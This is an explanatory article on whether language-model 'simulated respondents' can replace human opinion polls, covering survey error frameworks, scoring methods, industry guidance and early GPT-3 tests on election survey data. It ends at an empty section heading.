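# Can language models stand in for public opinion polls?

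## What polls measure and how models simulate respondents

An opinion poll estimates what a large population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. Since 2023 researchers have tried getting those answers from language models instead of people. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. The researcher gives it a *persona*, a description of a person by age, sex, party and so on, and asks it to answer a survey question as that person would. A model used this way is called a *simulated respondent*. Generating many such answers, usually one per persona, is called *silicon sampling*. A *synthetic poll* is an estimate of public opinion based on these answers, with no new answers from people.

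Some companies now sell survey "samples" with no human respondents, according to *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Gallup announced in spring 2026 that it was studying the technique, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, has run its own experiments but rules out publishing estimates from simulated respondents, as its methods chief Courtney Kennedy explains in the center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents (2026).

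### From a few thousand answers to a population

The survey that Pew Research Center ran in the last week of August 2026 is an example of an ordinary poll. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) defines the target population as adults living in the United States outside institutions. Pew draws home addresses at random from a Postal Service list, mails each household a letter containing some money, and invites the adult with the next birthday. Those who agree join a standing panel. For this survey, Pew invited 5,602 panelists and 5,166 answered, nearly all online and 169 by telephone.

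This is a probability sample because every member of the population on the list has a known chance of selection, so a pollster can calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 5,166 people and an even split, the formula gives about 1.4 percentage points. Pew reports 1.6 because its figure allows for the effect of weighting. For the 252 panelists born in 2001 or later, the margin is 7.5 points.

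After collecting answers, pollsters weight them so that the sample's makeup matches the population's. If people without a degree respond less often than graduates, the pollster gives more weight to the answers of those without one. Pew weights its panel to match census figures on age, sex, education and race, and targets for religion, party, internet use and the 2024 vote.

Many polls skip the random draw and use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered, usually for payment. Nobody knows how likely each person was to be selected, so the margin-of-error formula doesn't apply. Kennedy grants that opt-in polls may still come close to probability polls on a topline, the result for the whole population on one question. But opt-in polls have produced bad data on young adults and rare behaviour.

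### Why a substitute is attractive

Fewer people now respond to polls. The response rate for Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, and Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) put it at 6% for 2018. Morris and colleagues estimate that 0.5 to 2% of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Panels also have low response rates once recruitment and dropout are counted. In Pew's August survey, 92% of the invited panelists responded, but only 12% of the people asked to take the recruitment survey had done so, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. The combined response rate was therefore about 3%.

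Each refusal means another attempt, which costs money. In the 2026 talk *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. A model returns a thousand answers without recruitment, reminders or incentives.

The case for replacing polls is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Pew Research Center compared response rates with accuracy in 1997, 2003, 2012 and 2016 and found little relationship, and nonpartisan polls of the 2018 midterms were more accurate on average than midterm polls since 1998. Human answers can also be inexpensive. Morris and colleagues price 15,000 interviews on Verasight's panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or less than five dollars each. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are worst at simulating the populations that cost most to reach, which would mean that models save the most money where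 their answers are least trustworthy.

### Total survey error

The margin of error covers one source of error in a poll. According to *Linking Administrative Data* (2017), a paper on combining government records, newspapers and the public fixate on it, while survey methodologists trace much of the error in many surveys to the questionnaire, the fieldwork and the adjustment for nonresponse. Total survey error is the sum of all the ways a survey estimate can differ from the true value in the population. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call the framework the central organising structure of their field. They see its lasting value in the design stage, where a researcher has to trade one error against another and both against cost.

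The Total Survey Error framework has two branches, one covering who is asked and the other what the researcher learns from them. In *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, Pennay (2014) links each stage of a survey in both branches to a type of error.

On the first branch, *coverage error* occurs when part of the target population could not be selected for the survey. A poll that dials only landlines misses everyone who has just a mobile phone, about one in five Australian adults when Pennay's firm began dialling mobiles in 2011. *Sampling error* is chance variation between samples. Two careful polls of 1,000 people in the same week can put the president's approval at 41% and 44% even though no one has changed their mind. *Nonresponse error* occurs when the people who answer differ from those who do not. People who volunteer are also more willing to take surveys, so polls overstate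 volunteering, and weighting by age or education does not correct this. Pew now weights its panel on volunteering itself.

The second branch begins with *specification error*, a mismatch between what the researcher wants to know and what the question captures. A campaign that wants to know who will win, and asks all adults which candidate they prefer, may get accurate answers to the wrong question, since many of those adults will not vote. *Measurement error* is a difference between the answer on record and the respondent's true value. Over the telephone, for example, people tend to favour the last option they heard. *Processing error* enters after the answers are in, through coding, weighting or modelling. Kennedy mentions probability polls in recent elections that were far off because their pollsters had weighted them badly. (Pennay puts weighting on the first branch, as "adjustment error";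 the boundary is a matter of convention.)

Statisticians combine these errors in one quantity. Suppose a pollster could repeat the same poll many times, with the same method and fresh respondents. Write θ for the true value, θ̂ for the estimate from one repetition and *m* for the average of all the estimates. The mean squared error is the average of (θ̂ − θ)², and it splits in two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

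Bias is *m* − θ, the error that stays the same however often the pollster repeats the poll. Variance is the average of (θ̂ − *m*)², which measures how widely single polls scatter around their own average. Writing a poll's error as (θ̂ − *m*) + (*m* − θ), squaring it and averaging over repeated polls gives variance plus squared bias. The cross term drops out because θ̂ − *m* averages zero.

A larger sample reduces a poll's variance but not its bias. If a poll of 1,000 people on an evenly split question has a bias of 3 points, its variance is 2.5 squared points and its squared bias is 9, so the mean squared error is 11.5 and the typical error (its square root) is 3.4 points. With 10,000 people, the variance falls to 0.25, but the typical error is still 3.0 points. The same is true of silicon sampling, where extra respondents cost almost nothing. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated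 respondents to 5,000, their average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

Pennay adds that researchers seldom calculate the full quantity, because they would need to know the true value. Elections provide one, but answers to most opinion questions can only be checked against another survey, which has its own errors. Researchers disagree about whether the six categories apply to simulated respondents, and Rothschild and colleagues place a poll without humans essentially outside the framework.

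### How silicon sampling works

The researcher first needs a set of personas whose mix resembles the population. These can come from an existing survey or from census data. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), Argyle and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2023, prompted GPT-3 with descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For their 2026 test, Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey, and gave each persona one real person's age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence.

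Census files don't record party or past vote, which matter most for political questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises a test by Sen and colleagues on the 2024 presidential vote, in which adding attitudes such as party identification and ideology had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance. To fill in what the census files lack, Morris and colleagues trained statistical models on about 15,000 of Verasight's human interviews to predict each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial situation and news habits. Their synthetic poll thus required a good deal of human polling first, and any errors in the predictions passed into the personas.

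Next comes the prompt, the text that the model receives. A short one might read:

> You are a 52-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school, drive a school bus and earn $41,000 a year. You think of yourself as an independent. Answer the following survey question as this person would. "Should your town allow more apartment buildings?" Options: yes, no, not sure. Give the probability of each answer, adding up to 100%.

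Real prompts are often much longer. Morris and colleagues, for example, told GPT-5.4 in their prompt to reason from party and ideology first and then from the other traits. They also specified that "don't know" should make up 2 to 5% of answers on presidential approval and 18 to 35% on obscure policy questions. That may well make the output more realistic, but the share of "don't know" answers is then partly the researchers' own estimate.

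The model may return a single answer or write out a probability for every option, as in the example above. With some models, the researcher can also look up the probability the model computes for each answer as its next word. The choice of method affects the result. If each of 1,000 personas has a 60% chance of saying yes, averaging the probabilities gives 60% support, but taking each persona's most likely answer gives 100%.

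Finally, the researcher weights the personas, much as a pollster weights people, and combines their answers. If persona *i* has weight *wᵢ* and probability *pᵢ* of saying yes, the estimate is the sum of all *wᵢpᵢ* divided by the sum of the weights. The output has the same format as an ordinary survey file, with a row for each respondent and a column for each question, so standard software can calculate a margin of error for it. That margin reflects only the scatter among personas and does not account for the model's bias.

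All of these answers come from the text a company used to train the model, which ends at some cutoff date. *Using AI for Political Polling*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, describes asking an early version of GPT-3.5, with training data up to September 2021, about American intervention in the Ukraine war. Simulated liberals mostly opposed intervention and simulated conservatives supported it. By the time the human respondents answered, after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the two camps held the reverse positions. It is harder to detect the opposite problem, where the training text already contained the poll results and the model may match them because it memorized them. Only an out-of-sample test can rule that out, using results that did not exist when the company trained the model or when the researcher made the prediction.

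### Personas, digital twins and direct questions

The Ohio bus driver is a *demographic persona*, a handful of traits that thousands of people share. Some researchers add an invented life story. A *digital twin* represents one real individual, using detailed data about that person. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of long interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset for building twins, with over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. The industry uses the term loosely. Morris and colleagues put "digital twins" in their title, but each of their personas combines one person's census record with attitudes that a statistical model predicted, so it doesn't represent a real individual.

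Researchers can also skip personas and ask the model directly what percentage of Americans would choose each option. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), on surveys of security professionals, treats simulating individuals and asking about an aggregated population as separate modes of questioning. Asking directly takes one request instead of a thousand, but it yields no individual responses to break down by age or party. Morris and colleagues combined the two approaches by shifting every persona's probabilities until the total lay halfway between the persona-based estimate and the model's direct one. They concede that this makes the poll partly a population forecast, and they regard synthetic samples in general as predictions of opinion, not measurements of it.

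### How researchers score the results

The most common score is the *mean absolute error*, the average gap in percentage points between the synthetic and human shares across all answers, ignoring the sign. If people answer 40% approve, 55% disapprove and 5% don't know, and the model gives 43, 52 and 5, the gaps are 3, 3 and 0, and the mean absolute error is 2 points. But the model's estimate of the president's net approval is off by 6 points (−9 instead of −15), so errors on shares and errors on margins are not comparable. The mean absolute error also tends to be lower on questions with many options, because each share is smaller.

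A human poll would also have some error. To estimate it, Morris and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their own interviews and measured how far these differed from the full set. The result is a floor that a synthetic poll's error can at best approach.

*Root-mean-square error* squares each miss, averages the squares, and takes the square root of that average, so large misses count for more. Four forecasts that miss by 2, 2, 2 and 10 points have a mean absolute error of 4 and a root-mean-square error of 5.3. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) applies this score to the margin between the two parties' candidates.

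*Individual accuracy* is the share of real people whose own answer the simulated respondent reproduces. It needs a baseline because if nine in ten partisans vote for their party, a model can match nine in ten of them using only the party given in the persona. People also answer inconsistently, so some researchers divide the score by the rate at which respondents repeat their own answers. The twins built by Park and colleagues scored 85% on this adjusted measure, with the human answers collected two weeks apart. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, a score of 85% means that the twin matched the person's answer 68% of the time.

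A method can do well on averages and badly on individuals. Gligorić gives an example from a national diet survey. Among women in their late sixties with the same weight range and ethnicity and no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and the models could not distinguish between these women. That may not matter for a poll's topline results, but it does for a digital twin, which is meant to simulate a particular person.

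*Subgroup error* is the gap between the synthetic and the human result within one group, and an accurate topline can hide it. For example, if a population is half Democratic and half Republican, and 5% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans approve of the president, a model that estimates 17% and 73% is off by 12 points in both groups, but its topline of 45% is exactly right. Human figures for small groups are also imprecise. Pew's 252 youngest panelists have a margin of error of 7.5 points, so when a synthetic estimate differs from their result by 5 points, either figure could be wrong.

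## Applying survey error categories to simulated respondents

Survey researchers designed the total survey error framework for studies in which people answer or decline to answer questions. In 2026, two groups considered whether it still applies when a language model gives all the answers, and reached different conclusions.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body, published the report by Rothschild and colleagues in May 2026. The co-chairs of its task force work at Microsoft Research and Gallup, and other members come from NORC, SSRS and Pew, which all survey people. The task force sorts the uses of AI in surveys by risk. Drafting questions and summarising findings carry a manageable risk because a researcher can read and correct the draft. The risk is high when AI collects or analyses the data because nobody can read every exchange behind a result.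 The task force rates synthetic responses the riskiest of the core tasks.

The risk of using simulated respondents depends on what they are used for. A model can fill in a questionnaire before any person sees it, which may expose a broken skip pattern or a confusing question. It can also fill gaps in human data, such as skipped questions or groups with few respondents. The task force worries most about replacing human respondents altogether. Rothschild and colleagues avoid the phrase "synthetic sample" because nobody has drawn a sample. They place full replacement "basically outside the bounds of total survey error" because that framework starts from a human respondent, but they keep the framework, with some adaptation, for AI that assists with a survey of people.

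Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) instead adapted the framework to simulations. Their version, TS2E (after the title *Total simulated survey error*), attributes errors to the stages of designing a simulation, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*. In their review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, the academic statisticians Hou and Wang (2026) add that it traces errors of representation (who is asked) and of measurement (what the answers capture) through the whole simulated survey. A researcher whose synthetic poll is wrong can then look for the decision that caused the error. In the group's test on the 2024 presidential vote, described earlier, the decision that mattered most was whether to include political attitudes in the persona.

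That result applies more narrowly than it may seem to. Hou and Wang point out that people's prior attitudes already predict much of their answer to a political question, so predicting answers from those attitudes is a different task from predicting them from demographics alone. A company that has only respondents' age, sex and education learns little from the result. The election was also long over when the study appeared, so a model with recent training data could have learned the outcome from the news.

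### Coverage, sampling and nonresponse

Hou and Wang divide a simulated survey into the mix of personas and the rule by which the model turns a persona into an answer. The researcher controls the mix directly and can write a persona for anyone in a census file, including people who own no phone, so *coverage error* in the ordinary sense may shrink. It returns if the personas come from a survey that missed part of the population. A related problem is that the training text contains little from some groups. When a poll fails to reach such a group, the gap in the data is obvious, but a model generates answers for the group from what other people wrote, and those answers look like the rest of the data.

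Errors in the mix and errors in the answers can cancel. For each group, write *s* for its share of the population and *m* for its real average answer, and *s′* and *m′* for the same two quantities in the simulation. Summing over the groups, the error in the topline is

Σ(*s′* − *s*)*m′* + Σ*s*(*m′* − *m*)

A simulated poll can get overall support right even when both the mix of personas and the model's answers are wrong. Suppose graduates make up 40% of the population, and 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy. True support is 52%. A researcher makes 60% of the personas graduates, and the model puts support at 60% among graduates and 40% among everyone else. The simulated total is also 52%, because the error in the mix raises it by 4 points and the error in the answers lowers it by 4. The estimate for graduates is still 10 points too low.

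For simulated respondents, *sampling error* is the random variation from drawing a limited number of personas and answers. Researchers can reduce it as far as their computing budget allows. If the answers split evenly, the margin of error is about 3.1 points with 1,000 answers and about 0.3 with 100,000. But if only 44% of the public would say yes, the result is biased by 6 points at both sizes, and the larger simulation makes the wrong result look more certain. If the researcher repeated the smaller simulation many times, about 3% of its nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the larger one, practically none would.

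Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) conclude in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* that a researcher can generate too many answers. Their method chooses the number of simulated answers so that the confidence interval stays wide enough to allow for the difference between the simulated and the real population. Too few answers make the interval too wide to be useful.

Another way to express the limit is as the size of a random sample that would be as accurate as the simulation. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) makes this comparison using mean squared error. In its example, 1,000 simulated answers have a mean squared error of 38.5 squared points (36 from bias and 2.5 from sampling), the same as a random sample of 64 people who all respond truthfully. Increasing the number of simulated answers to 100,000 raises the equivalent sample to only about 68 people. Adding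 other models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If five models all overstate support by 6 points, so does their average, and their agreement may give the researcher false confidence. The paper also describes a test by Zerhoudi (2026) in which agreement among six models hid shared errors.

*Nonresponse error* almost disappears from the output, because simulated respondents nearly always answer. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) requested 9,000 answers from several models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, and got 8,911 valid answers and no refusals. Only five outputs counted as a respondent skipping the question. Another 70 were malformed, two had invalid values and 12 requests failed for technical reasons. The four combinations of country, persona and wording with the fewest valid answers all came from DeepSeek answering as older people under the same wording,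 so software failures can reduce the number of valid answers from one group, much as refusals do.

A model that answers every question does so even when it has little information about the respondent. In a test with GPT-5-mini, *Answering the persona, not the person* compared answers from full personas with those from personas that lacked the three most influential traits. Without those traits, the share going to the most common answer rose on average from 45% to 55%, and nothing in the output showed that information was missing.

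Human nonresponse still affects the evaluation of a synthetic poll because the benchmark is a human poll. If the two polls differ by 3 points, part of the gap may come from the people who refused to take the human survey. If the results match exactly, the synthetic poll has the same error as the human poll.

### Measurement and processing

*Measurement error* is harder to apply to simulated respondents. Psychologists traditionally write a recorded answer as *X* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the person's true value and *E* is the error. If a woman tells an interviewer that she voted when she stayed at home, her answer differs from her true value. The 52-year-old bus driver in the earlier example prompt has no true value, since she doesn't exist. For a digital twin, the standard can be the real person's answer. For a persona, it has to be the distribution of answers among real people with the same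 traits, and measurement error then becomes prediction error.

The researcher must also decide whether the simulation should reproduce human mistakes. A model that overstates turnout by as much as people do will predict poll results more accurately but estimate actual turnout less accurately.

Models have systematic tendencies too. *Answering the persona, not the person* used questions from the European Social Survey, an academic survey based on probability samples. Of the people surveyed, 33% described themselves as "quite interested" in politics. When simulating the same people, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that answer for 80% of them and GPT-5-mini for 89%. Both models also overstated how worried people were about climate change and how responsible they felt for reducing it. This resembles social desirability bias, the tendency of human respondents to give answers that make them look good. One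 suspected cause is the training that makes chatbots agreeable, though the study could not isolate its effect.

In a simulation, *processing error* can first arise when the researcher turns the model's output into a survey answer. The researcher may restrict the model to the listed options, read the probabilities it assigns to the next word, or let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. Hou and Wang report that *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight such methods and found that restricting the output worked best overall on closed political questions. Pollsters don't face quite the same choice, because people answering closed questions select an option themselves.

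Rothschild and colleagues expect some trade-offs between types of error. Using a model to fill gaps in human data may reduce coverage and nonresponse error but add processing error. The total error falls only if the model predicts the missing answers well enough, and the groups with the most gaps have the fewest human answers to check those predictions against.

### Specification error

The remaining category, *specification error*, raises the most serious objection to synthetic polls. A town that commissions a poll on apartment buildings wants to know what its residents think now. Each resident's answer is an observation of a person, however imperfect, while a simulated respondent estimates what someone with certain traits would say, based on text written before a cutoff date. Comparing the questionnaires will not reveal this mismatch, because the wording can be identical.

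Before discussing technical issues, Rothschild and colleagues point out that words such as "poll" and "public opinion" implied human answers until language models arrived, because there was no plausible alternative. They describe a generated answer as an approximation of what a person might say, and report that there is no consensus on when, if ever, it can replace a human answer without changing what a survey measures.

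The argument that a prediction is not a measurement rests on what would make the result change. Suppose a scandal turns many residents against the developer. Even a flawed poll taken the next week will register the shift, because the people answering have changed their minds. The synthetic poll will give the same result until someone updates the model or adds the scandal to the prompt. Even with the scandal in the prompt, the model still has to predict how residents reacted. The Ukraine example in the previous section shows how wrong such a prediction can be when events change political alignments.

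In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini and GPT-5-mini 31 attributes, including personal values, of each of 14,000 respondents from 28 countries. (Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples.) They compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with each respondent's own, and with an estimate of the average answer for people with the same attributes. After they corrected for each model's general tendency to answer too high or too low, Gemini's answers were 27% closer to this average than real people's answers were, and GPT-5-mini's were 46% closer, measured in squared distance. But the correlation with the individual respondents' answers was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The human answers came from a public data file, so the models may have been trained on them, but a model that had memorised individual records would probably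 have matched individuals much better.

The models therefore gave something close to the typical answer for a profile, and their answers depended on the profile far more than people's answers do. The 31 attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in human answers, but they produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Repeating the same prompts with GPT-5-mini did not restore the missing differences between people, because its answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people who shared the same attributes.

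How much harm this does depends on the purpose. Suppose ten people with identical traits rate a policy 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of ten, for an average of 6. A model that answers 6 for all of them is good enough for a researcher who needs only the average, but a campaign looking for strong supporters would miss the three people who gave an 8 or more. Models can also get the average wrong. Before the correction, the two models missed the average human answer by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations, a large gap for an attitude question.

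### Do ordinary polls rest on models too?

Pollsters also depend on models, especially when response rates are low. When 3% of the people a pollster approaches respond, the estimate depends on an assumption about the other 97%. Weighting assumes that, within each group, people who didn't respond think like those who did. If that assumption fails, so that even after weighting 50% of respondents say yes but only 44% of nonrespondents would, true support is 0.03 × 50 + 0.97 × 44, or about 44%. The human poll then has nearly the same 6-point bias as the simulation in the sampling example. Without any assumption about the nonrespondents, true support could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%.

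Published margins of error leave out error from nonresponse. In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error", the square root of the largest mean squared error that nonresponse could produce. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) cites research by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, who found that election polls were off by about twice as much as their sampling margins implied.

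Small-area estimation goes further, since statisticians accept its predictions even for places where nobody was interviewed. One common method is multilevel regression with poststratification. An analyst fits a regression to a national survey to estimate how support varies with education, age, region and so on. The analyst then averages the predicted support for each type of person, weighting by census counts for the district. If the regression predicts 62% support among graduates and 45% among others, and 30% of the district's adults are graduates, the estimate is about 50%.

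A synthetic poll therefore differs from a real one in the data its model learns from, not in its use of a model. The regression learns from people who have just answered the same question. If opinion changes next month, respondents' answers will change, and so will the estimate for the district. Even a biased poll can track a trend if the people who refuse keep differing from respondents in the same way. For example, a poll that overstates support by 6 points every month will still correctly show a 5-point fall. A language model with a fixed prompt isn't linked to current opinion in this way. A vendor can create a link by feeding in recent polls, but the result then depends on the human interviews it was supposed to replace.

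Analysts can also use fresh survey answers to measure the model's error, by holding some back, having the model predict them and counting the misses. Hou and Wang describe estimators that use this information from a human sample to correct the model's predictions, an approach with a long history in survey statistics. Without any human answers to the question, the analyst has no basis for a correction. Generating more simulated answers doesn't provide one, because they show only how the model behaves.

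The reply therefore works best when the model fills gaps in human data. When a real respondent skips a question, Hou and Wang treat a generated answer as imputation, the standard practice of estimating missing values, provided that the analysis accounts for why the answer is missing and how uncertain the estimate is. Rothschild and colleagues also see the resemblance to regression with poststratification, but they caution that a prompted model may extrapolate in ways no one can inspect, whereas a regression's assumptions are explicit. They consider this risk greater where human answers are sparse or absent, and with no human answers at all, the comparison with small-area estimation no longer holds.

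A synthetic poll can still be accurate, because a good forecast can be more accurate than a bad measurement. The distinction between forecasting and measuring matters less in elections, where the goal is to predict a future vote. A pre-election poll measures people's current intentions, which are only a guide to what they will do. Most opinion questions have no later event to predict, and the goal is to learn what people think now.

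### Testing a synthetic poll as a prediction

Rothschild and colleagues propose four criteria for AI in survey research, along with a checklist of what researchers should disclose. *Validity* is whether the model is doing the intended task. Warning signs include answers that aren't among the options, implausible combinations of answers and far too many refusals. *Performance* is how well the model does the task, judged by measures and thresholds that the researcher sets before using the results. When the model predicts answers, researchers should test it against separate responses from people in the target population, since it may do well on an old survey because the results were in its training data.

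Researchers can test *sensitivity* by rewording the prompt or switching to another model and checking whether the conclusion holds. *Reliability* is the consistency of results when the same procedure is repeated. Companies update their models without notice, so a monthly synthetic poll could show a trend that comes entirely from a software change. To detect this, the task force suggests regularly running a fixed set of reference data through the model.

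Performance matters more than the other criteria for a synthetic poll because it compares the results with human answers. A model that answered "50%" to every question would be perfectly reliable and insensitive to wording. But performance is also the criterion that a buyer can least often check. A buyer who has recent human answers to the question hardly needs the synthetic poll. Without them, the buyer has to rely on the model's record on other questions, and Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that success on one task carries over to another.

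Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another either, even for the same questions. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) argue that the choice of test should depend on how the simulated answers will be used. They distinguish between matching individuals, reproducing the spread of answers, and preserving relationships, such as differences between age groups. They applied this approach to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI at work, giving real respondents' profiles to Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four models were released after the survey, so some may have been trained on its results.

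Of the four language models, Claude came closest to individuals' answers, but others sometimes reproduced the spread of answers better. On general attitudes to AI, several models reproduced much of the real ordering of age and education groups but got the level of support wrong. They had particular trouble with attitudes to concrete uses of AI in the workplace. Conventional statistical models, trained on the survey's own answers, predicted individuals better than any of the language models and closely matched the averages. Their predictions varied much less than people's answers did, so treating a regression's predictions as respondents can also understate the differences between people.

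## GPT-3 and ChatGPT tested on the American National Election Studies

Two early tests of silicon sampling used the same human survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), and reached opposite conclusions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, concluded that GPT-3 reproduced American political opinion well enough for researchers to explore hypotheses on it before paying for human subjects. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT and warned against relying on the results. Argyle's group works at Brigham Young University and Bisbee's at Vanderbilt, and neither declared a commercial interest. Newer models have since replaced both, but the disagreement could arise with any model because it depends largely on which questions the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

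### Algorithmic fidelity

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, having trained it on text up to 2019. Argyle and colleagues argued that the model contained many biases, each resembling the outlook of a different part of the public, and that a suitable description could bring out the right one. Critics of such models had usually treated bias as a lean in one direction. Argyle and colleagues defined *algorithmic fidelity* as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups.

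They propose four criteria for it:

- Readers cannot tell generated answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between attitudes, demographics and behaviour as human data.

"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for fidelity. Its standard is repeated support across data sources, measures and groups, which leaves each researcher to decide how much fidelity is enough.

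"Out of One, Many" proposed silicon sampling because GPT-3's training text overrepresents some kinds of people. Drawing the personas from a survey corrects the mix of backgrounds, but not the model's predictions for people of a given background.

To test the first two criteria, the researchers used an earlier survey in which people had listed four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. GPT-3 wrote lists for personas matching 2,107 respondents, at a cost of $29. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. Four words give a judge little evidence, so the lists are a weak test of whether people can spot a machine. The party result is more informative,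 because it shows that the lists varied recognisably with the persona.

### Predicting votes from backstories

For the vote test, Argyle and colleagues turned each ANES respondent's answers into a short first-person text, which they call a backstory. One describes a 29-year-old white man from Louisiana, a strong Republican who goes to church and feels extremely good when he sees the American flag. It ends with the unfinished sentence "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". The researchers took the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the next word, added up those of the variants for each candidate ("Trump", "Donald", "Republican") and rescaled the two totals to sum to 100%. GPT-3 gave the Louisiana man a 96% probability of voting for Trump. To compare GPT-3 with individual voters, they counted any probability above 50% for Trump as a Republican vote.

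A full backstory had ten items: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discusses politics, feelings about the flag, and state of residence. The 2020 version lacked the last two.

GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the ANES respondents. It gave Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among respondents, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 error was the largest, at 6 points on Trump's share and 12 on the margin. The 2020 vote was an out-of-sample test because it took place after GPT-3's training text ended, whereas GPT-3 could have learned the results of the two earlier elections from that text.

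These comparisons are with the survey's respondents, not the electorate. Romney won about 48% of the two-party vote in 2012, so GPT-3 came close to a survey figure that was more than 7 points too low. Trump also won almost 48% in 2020, which happens to be closer to GPT-3's figure than to the survey's.

In their *Supplementary Materials*, Argyle and colleagues also report how often GPT-3's predicted vote matched the respondent's. The table gives the share of matches, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

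| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% (0.69) | 87% (0.73) | 89% (0.77) |
| Strong partisans | 97% (0.93) | 97% (0.95) | 97% (0.95) |
| Weak partisans | 74% (0.45) | 74% (0.46) | 82% (0.63) |
| Pure independents | 59% (0.16) | 62% (0.25) | 53% (0.02) |
| Liberals | 95% (0.43) | 95% (0.25) | 97% (0.51) |
| Black respondents | 97% (0.31) | 96% (0.51) | 94% (0.49) |

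Kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-3 matched 95% of liberals' votes in 2016, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Almost all liberals voted for Clinton, so chance agreement was about 93%. According to the paper, kappa becomes unreliable when nearly everyone in a group votes the same way. Even so, the 95% agreement shows little more than that GPT-3 got the group's overall lean right.

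GPT-3's one clear failure was with pure independents, who don't lean towards either party. In 2020 it matched 53% of their votes, when a coin toss would match half. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these people hard to predict, because they are torn between the candidates and less interested in politics. That is a fair defence of GPT-3, but the failure still matters because a campaign learns most from polling people whose votes it can't already guess.

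### GPT-3's answers to other questions

In a further test, the researchers gave GPT-3 a mock interview with a 2016 respondent's answers to eleven of twelve questions and had it answer the remaining one. They measured how closely answers to each pair of questions were associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer fully determines the other). The human and GPT-3 values differed by 0.026 on average, which they call "a stunning correspondence".

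That average lets positive and negative differences cancel. According to the supplement, the differences ranged from −0.17 to 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.067, so the typical gap was about 0.07, while most of the human values were below 0.25. In one of the largest gaps, the association between being interested in politics and discussing it was 0.40 among people and 0.16 in GPT-3's answers.

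The supplement also shows large errors in the overall percentages in this format. When "someone else" was an option alongside Trump and Clinton, about half of the simulated voters chose it, compared with about a tenth of the people. When GPT-3 had to fill in gender, it made about 80% of the respondents male. The earlier vote test could not have revealed the excess of "someone else" answers, because the researchers had discarded every answer that didn't refer to one of the two main candidates. A pollster who needs to measure third-party support can't discard those answers.

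### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

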